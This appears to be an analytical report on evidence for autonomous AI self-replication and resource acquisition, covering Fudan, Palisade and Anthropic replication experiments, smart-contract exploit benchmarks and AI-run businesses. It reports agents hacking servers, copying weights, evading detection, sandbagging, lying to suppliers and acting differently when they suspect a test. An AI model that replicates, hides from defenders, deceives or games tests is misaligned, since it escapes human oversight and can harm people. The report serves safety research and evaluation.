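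A failed test is also weaker evidence if the agent did not really try. In RepliBench, AISI saw models claim to have finished without taking any action, notice that the environment was simulated and then refuse, or skip parts of a task that seemed ethically dubious. Overseers in 2023 could edit refusals out by hand, but it is harder to spot an agent that leaves out a step without saying so. AISI has confirmed that models can deliberately underperform in subtle ways when told to, although by the end of 2025 it had not detected any deliberate underperformance during its test runs.

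Evaluators may also underestimate what a model can do even when it isn't deliberately underperforming. When AISI improved the scaffolding around one leading model, its score on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The best scaffolding needed only about 13% as much generated text to reach a 25% success rate as scaffolding that AISI had not optimised. Someone who stole or downloaded a model could make the same kind of improvement after the evaluation ended.

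So component tests are most useful while models fail them clearly and for reasons that evaluators understand. As scores rise, the tests become less informative, just when people most want to know the answer. A defender of the safety-margin argument can accept a perfect score and say that the difficulty was always in combining the parts. That reply is logically correct, but the defender can then no longer use the tests as support and needs other evidence that agents cannot combine the parts.

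### Replication tests as thresholds

Developers were early to use replication tests as triggers for stricter safeguards. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, sorted models into levels by how dangerous they might be. One sign that a model had reached the third level was "early signs of autonomous self-replication ability", which the policy defined as a 50% aggregate success rate on a list of tasks.

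Readers pointed out at the time that this wording made the test score the definition of the ability, so a model that scored 45% because its evaluators had used poor scaffolding would, by definition, show no early signs. It would have been better to define the ability separately and treat the score as evidence of it. An average over tasks is also an odd measure for an operation whose parts are all necessary. One model could score 50% by succeeding half the time at every task, and another by always succeeding at half the tasks and never at the rest. The second model has no chance of completing the whole operation by that route. The average is more defensible as an early warning, since a warning should come well before the ability does.

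Anthropic and OpenAI have both since reduced the role of replication in their frameworks, according to the website Live in the Future. It reports that Anthropic removed self-replication from the thresholds that trigger its highest safeguards, and OpenAI reclassified it as a research topic, in the same twelve months that success rates on a replication test rose from 6% to 81%. The site concludes that the companies relaxed their guardrails as capabilities increased. The timing is uncomfortable, but it doesn't show that they made the changes because their models were about to cross the threshold. They may equally have decided that a score on component tasks was a poor trigger, for the reasons above. Both companies still treat replication as a danger. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), a paper from Palisade Research, lists them among the companies that identify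 it as a key capability in loss-of-control scenarios, and Anthropic published its own experiments on it in October 2026.

A company that replaces a threshold with a research topic, whatever its motive, gives up its advance commitment to act when a score is reached and commits only to keep studying the risk. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI partly fills this gap by requiring developers to assess four systemic risks, including loss of control. However, a duty to assess a risk does not settle which result should stop a release.

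### How failures compound

A pass@10 score of 50% sounds like a coin toss, but the chance on any one attempt can be far lower. If every attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, then

1 − (1 − p)^10 = 0.5

which gives p ≈ 0.067, or about 7%. An agent that fails fourteen times out of fifteen would still score roughly 50%. The score could also conceal something better. If a family's score is an average over its tasks, an agent that always solves half of them and never solves the others gets 50% too. In either case the scorer picks out the successful attempt, a service that nobody provides to an agent at large.

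Combining parts lowers the odds of success further. Suppose an operation has ten steps, the agent succeeds at each with probability 0.9, and any failure ends the operation. The chance of completing it is 0.9^10, about 35%. If the agent can retry each failed step once without penalty, the chance of getting through a step rises to 1 − 0.1² = 0.99, and the chance of getting through all ten rises to 0.99^10, about 90%.

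Real failures often fall somewhere between fatal and free. Let d be the probability that a failed first try ends the operation, because it sets off an alarm, say, or uses up the only account the agent has. The chance of getting through one step is then

q = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)p

The first term is success at the first try. The second is a failure, followed by survival, followed by success at the second try. With p = 0.9 and d = 0.3, q is 0.963, and ten such steps succeed together about 69% of the time. The same calculation for other levels of skill gives:

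| Success per try | Ten steps, no retries | One retry, 30% of first failures fatal | One free retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 40% | 66% |
| 90% | 35% | 69% | 90% |
| 95% | 60% | 84% | 98% |
| 99% | 90% | 97% | 99.9% |

An agent with an 80% success rate per try completes the operation two times in three if it can retry after a mistake, but only one time in nine if it can't. At 99% per try, the ability to retry hardly matters. Defenders who rely on alarms and lockouts to penalize mistakes therefore lose this protection as agents become more dependable, because it only works when agents make mistakes.

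In the first column, a rise in per-step success from 80% to 95%, which looks like ordinary progress on a benchmark, raises success on the whole operation from 11% to 60%. End-to-end success can thus seem to arrive suddenly even when the parts improve steadily. Moderate component scores are also compatible with almost no chance of completing the whole operation. An agent with a 50% chance of completing each of ten steps within ten tries would complete all of them in about one run in a thousand.

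None of these figures is an estimate for a real agent. The number of steps, ten, is arbitrary, because whoever writes the list could split one step with a 90% chance of success into two with about 95% each. The more serious assumption is that the steps are independent, which can fail in several places.

Retries help less when an agent always fails at the same steps, as GPT-5 always failed some of METR's tasks. If half of the 10% failure rate comes from steps the agent cannot do, one retry per step raises the chance of completing all ten steps to about 58% instead of 90%. An agent that can work out why it failed and find another way does better, which is why the 2023 definition of ARA included adaptation.

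Success at different steps is probably not independent either. An agent that is good at setting up one kind of server is probably good at setting up another, which makes completing the whole operation more likely than the product of the step scores suggests. Suppose an operation has ten steps, each with a 90% success rate. If an agent that gets through the first step always gets through the rest, it completes the operation 90% of the time. If instead exactly one step fails on every run, with failures spread evenly across the steps, the agent never completes the operation. An evaluator who has only the step scores can't determine where between 0% and 90% the operation's success rate lies.

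A component test also starts each step in a clean environment, which the evaluator has set up with everything the agent needs. In a real operation, the agent starts the seventh step from whatever it left behind after the sixth, including errors it hasn't noticed. An agent that completes a step 90% of the time from a clean start may succeed much less often from a messy one. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, found something similar in small models, which could complete many of the individual steps of replication but made mistakes when putting them together.

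### Whether the failure rate stays constant

Long operations don't always divide neatly into steps, and for these it is easier to think of a rate of failure per hour of work. If the rate is constant, an agent with a 50% time horizon h completes a task of length t with probability

2^(−t/h)

since each further stretch of length h halves the chance. A task five times longer than the horizon then succeeds about 3% of the time, against about 20% on METR's logistic curve.

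The difference grows quickly with the length of the task. If an agent with a twelve-hour horizon attempts an operation that would take a skilled person 240 hours, or six working weeks, a constant failure rate gives it about a one-in-a-million chance of success, while the logistic curve gives it about 7%. The 7% isn't very reliable, because this far beyond the horizon it depends heavily on the exact slope of the curve. But only the one-in-a-million chance would be a safety margin, so anyone who claims that long operations are out of reach needs to state which kind of failure rate they assume.

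METR's data favour a failure rate that falls as a run goes on. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon at 80% success is five times shorter than at 50%, whereas a constant rate would make it about three times shorter. One possible explanation is that agents recover from many of their errors, so a longer task gives them more chances to fix mistakes as well as to make them. Another is that the tasks differ. If an agent finds some long tasks easy and others impossible, the impossible ones account for most of the early failures, and the runs that survive are mostly on easy tasks. The failure rate then falls even though no single run becomes less likely to fail as it goes on. GPT-5's record, with some tasks always solved and others never, seems to fit the second explanation better. If that explanation is right, a curve fitted to software tasks can't show whether replication is one of the easy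 tasks.

The rate of discovery could also rise over time, because a hidden agent leaves more traces and people who suspect something search harder. METR's tasks can't measure this effect because no one is searching in them. Staying hidden also has no end point. With a constant 10% chance of discovery each month, a copy has about a 28% chance of lasting a year, and at any constant rate above zero, someone eventually finds it. A copy has a real chance of lasting indefinitely only if its risk of discovery falls fast enough, for instance because people stop looking. These calculations apply to a single copy, and an agent that replaces lost copies faster than people find them could survive even if every copy is eventually found.

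### The October 2026 review of the evidence

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded the research on replication and seven other properties, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. For each of 19 studies, three of the authors separately judged whether it measured what it was supposed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would carry over to the real world.

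Uuk and colleagues gave replication their lowest rating, "Speculative", based on two studies. They counted RepliBench as weak evidence against the ability, and a 2025 study by Pan and colleagues, which reported that models could copy themselves, as weak evidence for it. Neither study showed an agent replicating over a sustained period through a realistic chain of obstacles. The reviewers called the gap between doing the component tasks and replicating under realistic constraints "substantial".

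Replication's "Speculative" rating is less dismissive than it sounds, because Uuk and colleagues grade the quality and direction of evidence, not the probability of the danger. They assign that label when equally good studies disagree, and they gave the two studies here identical marks for quality. Either study alone would have earned a stronger rating. Under more generous scoring, replication would have been rated "Weakly plausible".

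The two studies also probably do not disagree. Pan and colleagues tested whether an agent could copy itself to a place it could already access. RepliBench tested a longer list of abilities, including getting that access and keeping it. A model could easily pass the first test and fail the second, and Uuk and colleagues describe the studies as complementary. Uuk and colleagues also set out to assess whether *near-future* systems would have these properties, and RepliBench provides mixed evidence about that. It found that the models of early 2025 were not a credible threat of self-replication, but that they were improving rapidly and the ability could emerge soon.

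The bigger limitation is that the review's evidence is old. The review came out in October 2026, but its search for studies ended in August 2025, and the newest models in those studies date from the middle of that year. It therefore doesn't assess any of the end-to-end replication experiments of 2026. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that such assessments may always lag behind the models. The word "substantial" describes the gap between parts and whole in research up to mid-2025, so it is not a finding about current agents.

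They also suggest that responsible researchers may never be able to run a fully realistic test of the most dangerous abilities, and this point will hold up better over time. AISI ran into this difficulty when it gave agents internet access in a hacking evaluation, to match the tools a real attacker would have. In a small number of runs, the agents used that access to act against real people. AISI paused its riskiest evaluations. By October 2026 it had resumed most of its testing, with tighter limits on internet access and with staff or software monitoring runs as they happen (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). These precautions are sensible, but each makes a test less realistic. An end-to-end test under such limits can show whether an agent can complete the steps in sequence, but it will still tend to leave out suspicious providers who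 close accounts and investigators who come looking for the agent, which are among the main reasons for thinking that replication is messy.

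## Copying a model's weights and starting a working copy

Copying weights is the strongest example for the clear-goal argument. To copy a model, someone moves large files to another machine, installs the software that runs them and checks that the copy responds. Several research groups have now had agents do all of this in a single run, so the argument no longer depends on adding up scores for separate steps.

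### What counts as a working copy

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai et al., 2025) defines an AI system as having replicated itself if, with no human help, it has made a running copy on another device, the copy can do whatever the original can, and the copy would keep running if the original stopped. Copied files that never run don't count, and neither does a weaker model that couldn't replicate itself in turn. Copying only the scaffolding doesn't count either, because if the copied software still sends its requests to a model on OpenAI's servers, OpenAI can stop both the original and the copy by switching that model off.

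A working copy must answer requests and be able to copy itself. An agent can check in seconds whether the copy answers requests. Testing whether it can copy itself takes another complete run, and most published success rates don't include that test.

### Public, readable and guarded weights

The difficulty of copying a model depends on where its weights are stored. The weights of an open-weight model are on public websites, so an agent needs only a suitable machine and an internet connection to get a copy. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, published in May 2026 by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, describes tests in which agents were told to copy a model from the machine they were working on. A minority worked out that the same model was available online and downloaded it instead, though nobody had suggested this.

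In other cases the agent can already read the weights. This is normal when someone runs both an open-weight model and its scaffolding on their own computer. Making a working copy then takes a large file transfer (about 119 gigabytes for the biggest model that Palisade used) and some installation work.

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models on guarded servers. An agent built on one of these models sends requests to the company and gets answers back, so it has no more access to the weights than a paying customer. To copy the weights, it would first have to steal them from an organisation with security staff and good reason to watch for theft. RepliBench included tasks in which models tried to move weights past security, and the models of early 2025 struggled with the more realistic defences. None of the end-to-end tests described below includes such a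 theft.

The models that are easiest to copy are therefore not the most capable ones. Palisade points out that a capable system might avoid copying its own weights by training a smaller model to imitate it or by using a different model. Under Pan and colleagues' definition, this would not be self-replication if the new model could do less than the original, but it might still be dangerous.

### The Fudan experiments

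Pan and colleagues at Fudan University tested 32 AI systems, giving each ten trials. Each system combined an open-weight model with the same scaffolding, the program that lets a model act as an agent. They told each system to replicate itself as a new running instance on another machine. The system had to log in to a service that allotted the machine, move its weights and software there, install whatever was missing, and start both the model and the scaffolding. It had 40 minutes to two hours, depending on the model's size. A trial succeeded if both programs were running and the copy replied when a tester greeted it.

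Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once. The best two, built on models from Mistral and from Alibaba's Qwen family, each succeeded in 70% of trials. A Qwen model with about 14 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), small enough to run on a mid-range personal computer, succeeded in 30%. These rates are rough because each system had only ten trials. Seven successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 93%.

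Models with higher scores on a public benchmark of general ability replicated more often (r = 0.69), and only models that scored above 39 succeeded. This is some evidence that ordinary skill in areas like language and coding carries over to dangerous acts, since the developers presumably did not train these models to copy themselves. The 32 models are weaker evidence than 32 independent data points would be, because many of them come from the same few families.

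The obvious objection is that the agents had a lot of help. Their instructions included the login service's address and password, and their own files included a ready-made program for starting the model. The new machine was unguarded and already had a suitable graphics processor (GPU, the kind of chip that runs most large models). The agents still had to find the right files, move them, run them and read error messages, but a competent system administrator does this routinely and could automate it with a short script.

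Pan and colleagues gave the agents no written procedure and deliberately left some necessary software off the list of things to install, so an agent had to notice the gap. Twenty-one of the 32 systems never completed the task. Those that did usually started with a vague plan and filled it in as they went. In one run of 32 steps, a Qwen model at first planned only to get access, start the new machine and then "proceed to replicate myself", and it worked out the details after looking around. Some agents also shut down other programs that were in their way. The experiment shows that early open-weight models could handle the unguarded part of the job, but it doesn't show whether they could have got hold of a machine that nobody had given them.

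### Palisade's tests, with a break-in

Palisade added the missing stage by giving an agent a single set of instructions to break into a named server, get the login details for the machine behind it, and set up a working copy of a model there. The researchers tracked four milestones for the break-in and four for the copying, and counted a run as successful if the copy answered requests. In all, they did more than 1,000 runs with 22 versions of the instructions, some of which described the exercise as a competition or a safety test.

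The open-weight Qwen models copied their own weights. The Claude and GPT models couldn't, because their weights are on their developers' servers, so they copied Qwen3.5-122B, which the researchers had put on the agent's machine. The study's highest score is therefore for installing another company's model on a hacked computer, which isn't self-replication in Pan and colleagues' sense.

| Model | Took full control of the target | Made a working copy | Made a working copy, counting refusals as failures |
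|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 96% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 91% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 94% | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 64% | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 81% | 13% | 13% |
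| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 33% | 27% |

The first two columns of results leave out runs in which the agent refused. This is the right way to measure ability, but it excludes many runs for some models. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, and Qwen3.5-122B in 77 of 124. The refusals were also erratic. Qwen3.5-122B never refused to attack the second target in a series but refused 78% of the time at the third stage. The researchers suspect this was partly because of the name of one of the targets. A refusal that depends on a server's name is a weak safeguard, and anyone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing.

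The 6% and 81% scores that news reports repeated are for Anthropic's Opus 4 and Opus 4.6, which are nine months apart. Three other models scored zero. Casanova-Mazet, an expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, thought the trajectory was new, and the data support this. Even with only 36 runs for each model, the plausible range for Opus 4 (about 2% to 18%) is far below the range for Opus 4.6 (about 65% to 90%).

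#### Where the runs failed

Qwen3.5-122B did not refuse in 47 runs, and in 17 of those it never took full control of the target. In the other 30, it was supposed to start a second agent to do the copying, but it failed to in 15. Of the 15 second agents it did start, three couldn't find the model's files, three found them but couldn't move them, and nine produced a working copy. More runs failed at starting the second agent than at any other single step, though slightly more failed during the break-in as a whole.

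The researchers had split the work between two agents because one would have run out of working memory. They blame most of the failures after the handover on overfull memory and on transfers that took too long, "rather than capability limits". That is a little generous, since managing its own memory is an ability an agent can lack. But better scaffolding can fix this kind of fault, and nobody had tuned the scaffolding for this task. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models worked as single agents, so their scores are not strictly comparable with Qwen's.

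Newer Claude models got further before failing. Opus 4 took control of the target in all 36 runs but moved the weights in only 8. Opus 4.5 moved them in 32 of 37 runs but got the copy to answer in only 6. Opus 4.6 moved them in 35 of 36 and got an answer in 29.

This pattern is a problem for both sides of the dispute. GPT-5 broke into nearly every target but never produced a working copy, even though copying had a clear test of success and nobody was resisting it, so a checkable goal was not enough to make it competent. Seven months later, however, GPT-5.4 succeeded a third of the time. The clear-goal argument is better here as a prediction of what agents will soon be able to do than as a description of what they can already do. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since March 2026, so the scores in the table are more likely to understate than overstate what current models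 can do.

#### Whether the copies could copy themselves

Palisade also started from machines that an agent had already set up successfully and had the Qwen3.5-122B copies there attack a second target, then had copies of those attack a third. The success rate was 9% at the second target and 6% at the third. With the 19% rate at the first target, the chance of three successes in a row is about one in a thousand, if the stages are independent.

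In a separate demonstration, the smaller Qwen3.6-27B did complete such a chain. It started on a machine in Canada and copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, exploiting a different weakness each time. Each copy received the same instructions as the original, and no human intervened after the first instruction. One completed chain doesn't show how often an agent would succeed.

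Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter on AI research, describes another end-to-end test with a different pattern of success across the stages. The agent found weaknesses about 80% of the time, exploited them 53% of the time and replicated 88% of the time, for an overall success rate of about 37%. Copying was the easiest stage, but the researchers had given the agent ready-made tools for it. How hard copying looks in any of these studies depends a good deal on how much of the work the researchers did beforehand.

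### Anthropic's tests on cheap hardware

Palisade's targets all had the expensive GPUs that large models usually need. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman of Anthropic looked at whether models could spread without them, on devices such as smart ovens and cheap television boxes. A model that spread this way would be hard to shut down because there would be no central place to switch it off.

In one experiment on unfamiliar hardware, an agent built on a model with 9 billion parameters had to get a model running on nine types of device, and it succeeded on eight. Ordinary malware is bad at this part of replication because a fixed program fails on a system its author did not anticipate, whereas an agent can read the error message and try something else. According to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, the agent ran on Qwen3.5-9B but installed Llama 3.1-8B,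 so it wasn't installing itself.

Another experiment tested whether very cheap machines could run a useful model. The researchers spread a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android television boxes, which cost $55 each. It produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. At that speed, a 1,000-token reply takes about 43 minutes, and an agent that needed 100,000 tokens to set up its next copy would take three days just to generate them. Zhou and Freeman therefore expect that such replicators would take days to double in number. The researchers set up the boxes themselves, so the experiment tested only the hardware's capacity to run the model.

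The end-to-end test used eight simulated Android devices on a closed network. An agent had to find the other devices, get onto them, install a model and repeat the process from there. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model tested that completed the whole cycle. It reached all eight devices in four of five trials and, according to 华尔街见闻, seven in the other. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer failed to complete the cycle because they made mistakes combining the steps.

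The simulated devices in this test accepted connections without any login, so Zhou and Freeman call the result an upper bound on success in the real world. The devices were also too small to run GLM-5.2, so it directed everything from a separate server while the agents installed the much weaker Llama model. Nothing replicated itself by Pan and colleagues' definition. Switching off the server would have stopped the spread, and the Llama copies left behind probably could not have continued it, since models of that size did poorly when they had to combine the steps.

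Zhou and Freeman also forecast that if small models keep improving at their historical rate, one will match GLM-5.2 on this test by the end of 2026, and that small models carrying their own weights from device to device may be possible soon after. They call the estimate rough. As of early December, the deadline is a few weeks away, so it is too soon to call the forecast a failure. A small model that met it would remove the need for a separate server, which is the more serious of the two concessions, but it would still have been tested on devices that required no login.

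### Notes that one copy leaves for the next

According to 华尔街见闻, Zhou and Freeman also tested a simple way for agents to learn from failure. When an agent got stuck while setting up a model on an unfamiliar device, the scaffolding started a fresh agent and gave it the old one's notes on the errors it had met, what it had tried and its diagnosis of what had gone wrong. They ran Qwen3.5-9B through six generations. The first succeeded 45% of the time, and later ones succeeded between 61% and 84% of the time. The model's weights stayed the same throughout, so all the improvement came from outside the model.

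Some of that improvement could come from having more attempts. Without notes, an agent with a 45% chance on each independent attempt has a 70% chance of at least one success in two attempts and an 83% chance in three. If the later figures count every device solved so far, repeated attempts would explain them about as well as the notes do. If they are success rates for fresh attempts, as the article presents them, the notes made a real difference. Another result in the same article suggests that the notes' content mattered, because a list of specific errors helped the small model more than access to a far stronger model did. The researchers let it ask Claude Opus 4.8 for help when it was stuck, but its results didn't improve, apparently because it didn't know what to ask.

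Inherited notes are a very simple way to achieve a modest version of the adaptation required by the 2023 definition of autonomous replication and adaptation. They work only if the failed agent's notes survive and the next agent faces much the same problem, as was the case in the laboratory. Wiping the machine after a failed attempt may erase the notes, and a security team that keeps a copy has a written account of what the intruder tried.

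### Whether the targets were too easy

The main criticism of the 2026 experiments is that the researchers made them too easy. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the operating system Rocky Linux, wrote that Anthropic's tests involved no self-replication, no hacking and no agency, and that the set-up was engineered to succeed. The Dispute Index records similar objections from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register. The outside experts in Live Science thought it was too soon to panic about Palisade's results.

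Kurtzer is right about the hacking, since getting into a device with no login doesn't require any, and is also right about self-replication on any strict definition. Palisade's tests did involve hacking, but each target had one known type of weakness that was easy to exploit. None had the protections company servers usually have, such as filters on incoming traffic or software that detects intruders. Each target also stored the underlying machine's login details where a successful intruder could read them, which real web applications rarely do. The instructions named the target, so the agent never had to find one.

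Palisade concedes all of this, but responds that the weaknesses are of types regularly found in real software, that agents are getting better at breaking into systems anyway, and that the study's main contribution concerns what happens after a break-in. This is reasonable, because a study of copying can use systems that are easy to break into if other research measures how well agents get into hardened ones.

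But the targets were also easy after the break-in. Each time, a machine with a suitable GPU, enough disk space and no monitoring was available, so the agent could move 119 gigabytes unnoticed. Harder targets would lower the success rate of the copying stage too, so one can't simply multiply this study's copying scores by a break-in rate from another study.

How realistic soft targets are also depends on the kind of machine. They are plausible for cheap household devices. According to 华尔街见闻, a criminal network called Kimwolf had taken over more than two million devices at its peak, most of them television boxes and routers of the sort Anthropic tested. But these devices have so little computing power that a model has to be either small or very slow to run on them. Servers with powerful GPUs could run a much better model, but few are open to the internet, and they are expensive enough that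 their owners would notice someone else using them. Palisade's researchers think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding GPU servers that are both reachable and exploitable, which they did not test. This obstacle shrinks as smaller models improve. Qwen3.6-27B, which did better than a Qwen model more than four times its size, is already small enough to run on high-end consumer hardware.

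### How well specified the act is

With nobody resisting, copying weights has all six of the properties that make a task well specified. With an active defender it loses several of them:

| Property | Nobody resisting | An active defender |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable end state | Yes: the copy answers and can make another | Yes |
| A check the agent can run itself | Yes: it sends the copy a request | Partly: it can't tell whether anyone has noticed |
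| Signs of progress | Yes: files arrive and error messages change | Partly: work on the copy is visible, suspicion is not |
| Free retries | Nearly: a failure costs some time and disk space | No: a failure may raise an alarm or close the way in |
| No adapting opponent | Yes | No |
| Definite end | Yes, once the copy has passed its test | No, if the copy has to stay running |

When nobody is trying to stop the agent, the premise that harmful autonomy is messy is false. An agent that copies a public model to a machine its user has rented is doing ordinary technical work. Once it had control of the target, Opus 4.6 produced a working copy 83% of the time. If it could retry once without penalty, and the two attempts were independent, it would succeed 97% of the time.

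A defender can end the operation after a failed attempt, or find and delete a copy that is already working. If half of all failed attempts alerted someone who then ended the operation, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 90% of the time with a single retry, instead of 97%. Qwen3.5-122B, which succeeded in 30% of the runs where it had control, would lose more, reaching about 40% with a retry instead of 51%. Skill at copying doesn't protect a working copy from deletion, and the copying makes it easier to find, because moving a model produces a very large file transfer and running one keeps the processors busy. Palisade notes that defenders may still miss it, because companies that work with AI move large models around all the time, and because each replication took only 30 to 60 minutes, while the median organisation in a 2024 industry survey took ten days to detect an intruder.

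Guarded weights are the hardest case. The thief faces an opponent from the first step, gets few attempts, and has to move an unusually valuable file out of a place whose owners expect theft. Success is defined the same way as for a public model, and here that definition is a very poor guide to how hard the job is.

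## Acquiring money and computing power

A copied model needs a machine to run on. An agent outside its developer's control would have to earn or steal the money for one, or use someone else's processors. Success looks easy to define in each case, because anyone can read a bank balance or count processors. Yet agents have taken millions of dollars in simulated thefts and mostly lost money running real businesses, even though a bank balance measures success at both.

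### What a balance leaves out

An account balance doesn't show whether the agent can keep or spend the money. A bank may freeze the account, a customer may demand a refund, and a company that rents out computers may turn away a buyer it can't identify.

It also doesn't show what running the agent cost. An agent called Mona, built on Google's Gemini, runs a café in Stockholm. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports that the café records fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many of those days, processing the text that Mona reads and writes costs at least as much as the café takes in.

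How much money is enough depends on what it is for. Suppose that a machine able to run a capable model rents for $2 an hour, or $17,520 a year. Then $3,700 keeps one copy going for about two and a half months, and $3.7 million keeps about 210 copies going for a year. Growth takes more than survival. If each copy earns r dollars a month and costs c to run, setting up another copy costs s, and the agents reinvest everything, the number of copies doubles in about

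T = s × ln 2 / (r − c)

months. With a set-up cost of $1,000 and a profit of $100 a month, that is about seven months. With a profit of $10 a month it is nearly six years, and if r is below c, the copies use up their savings and stop. The formula assumes that the hundredth copy earns as much as the first, which is unlikely if they all compete for the same customers or the same victims.

### Stealing from faulty financial software

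Smart contracts are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money automatically. A flaw in one can let a stranger take other people's funds. Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a 2025 project with Anthropic, collected 405 contracts that thieves had exploited between 2020 and 2025, and had ten models attack them in simulation. Each attempt lasted up to an hour and succeeded if the agent's balance had risen by at least a set amount by the end. With eight attempts at each contract, the models collectively exploited 207 of them and took $550 million in simulated money.

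The models' training data may have included accounts of the older thefts. Of 34 contracts that thieves exploited after that data ended, the three best models successfully exploited 19, for up to $4.6 million. Two of the 19 accounted for 92% of that sum, which leaves an average of about $22,000 for each of the others. The total therefore depends mostly on whether a few contracts holding large sums happen to be faulty.

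Anthropic has since repeated the test with 12 newer contracts. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took a simulated $35 million, about 75% more than the next-best model. It also reports that simulated takings have recently doubled every 0.7 months from one model to the next. That can't go on for long with the same 12 contracts, because Mythos Preview has already exploited every one and the money in them is limited.

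In all these tests, the contracts were already known to be faulty. A thief has to find the faulty ones, so Xiao and colleagues also ran agents on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. GPT-5 found two that it could exploit, for $3,694 in simulated revenue. Running it on all the contracts cost $3,476, which left a profit of $218.

Even that small profit depended on reaching the contracts before anyone else. While Xiao and colleagues were arranging to rescue the roughly $2,500 in the first contract, an anonymous volunteer recovered it and returned it to its owners. Four days after the agent found the second flaw, a real thief used it to take about $1,000. If GPT-5 had actually been stealing and the volunteer had reached the first contract first, GPT-5 would have taken in roughly $1,200 but lost more than $2,000 overall.

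GPT-5 is now an old model, and newer models have probably made these attacks more profitable. Over four generations of Claude, the median amount of text a model needed to produce a successful exploit fell by about 70%. But contract owners and other thieves can use the same agents to find flaws first, so there may be less left to steal even as each search gets cheaper.

### Running a business

Researchers have more directly tested trade, the legal way to make money. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) tested agents on running a simulated vending machine, partly because many scenarios of dangerous AI require the AI to acquire capital. Some models from early 2025 usually made a profit, but every model had runs that failed when it misread a delivery date, forgot an order or got stuck in a loop of irrelevant activity.

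Agents are now much steadier. In *Vending-Bench 2*, from Andon Labs, the company Petersson co-founded, an agent starts with $500 and has a simulated year to increase it, while some suppliers try to cheat it and dissatisfied customers demand refunds. By September 2026 the best model, GPT-6 Astra, finished with $15,515 on average. Epoch AI estimates that a strong human strategy would reach about $63,000, so agents could still improve a lot. The simulated earnings already exceed the cost of computing. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), a run costs $810 with Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol, which finished with $14,428.

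Some of the agents lied to get better prices. Claude Opus 5.5 once told a new supplier that its old supplier's prices were about a fifth lower than they really were. But lying wasn't necessary for success, since Astra earned the most and Andon Labs never caught it lying.

General ability didn't guarantee success either. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an item from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth on this test, although it is one of the two models at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index. It identified the scenario as a test, treated setbacks such as a supplier's bankruptcy as possible traps, placed orders too small for wholesale prices, and bargained weakly. Its low score may reflect how it behaves when it detects a possible test as much as its trading ability.

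#### Anthropic's shop

In 2025 Anthropic let an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The agent lost money, and Anthropic's *Project Vend* lists errors that have little to do with technical skill. When the agent was offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, it promised only to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, gave discounts to anyone who pressed for them, and for a while told customers to pay into an account it had made up. When someone pointed out that almost all its customers qualified for its staff discount, it agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but offered them again within days.

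Anthropic thought better tools and stronger models would fix many of these faults, and it was largely right. Anthropic reports that weeks with a loss mostly disappeared in the second phase. The Decoder credits the improvement to newer Claude models, more elaborate software and new locations. By June 2026, Petersson was telling Fortune that he didn't think humans could do much better with the machine.

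Petersson sells this technology, but the improvement is real and is evidence against treating errors of judgement as permanent. The shop had an easier job than most businesses, though, because its customers worked in the building and Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves. An agent also can't keep what it earns if strangers can persuade it to give its property away. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), a machine that Andon Labs had helped to set up elsewhere went bankrupt after Wall Street Journal reporters talked it into giving away its entire stock.

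Mona had to manage more on its own. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, describes how it competently arranged electricity, permits and job advertisements, then ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. In about a month it spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget and took in $5,700. Some of the spending was the normal cost of opening a café, but the café was still not making a profit in November.

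#### Businesses started from nothing

In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, agents had to think of a business as well as run it. Three models each started five real companies with $1,000 apiece and had 77 hours to make a profit. None of the 15 companies did.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per company |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
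| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

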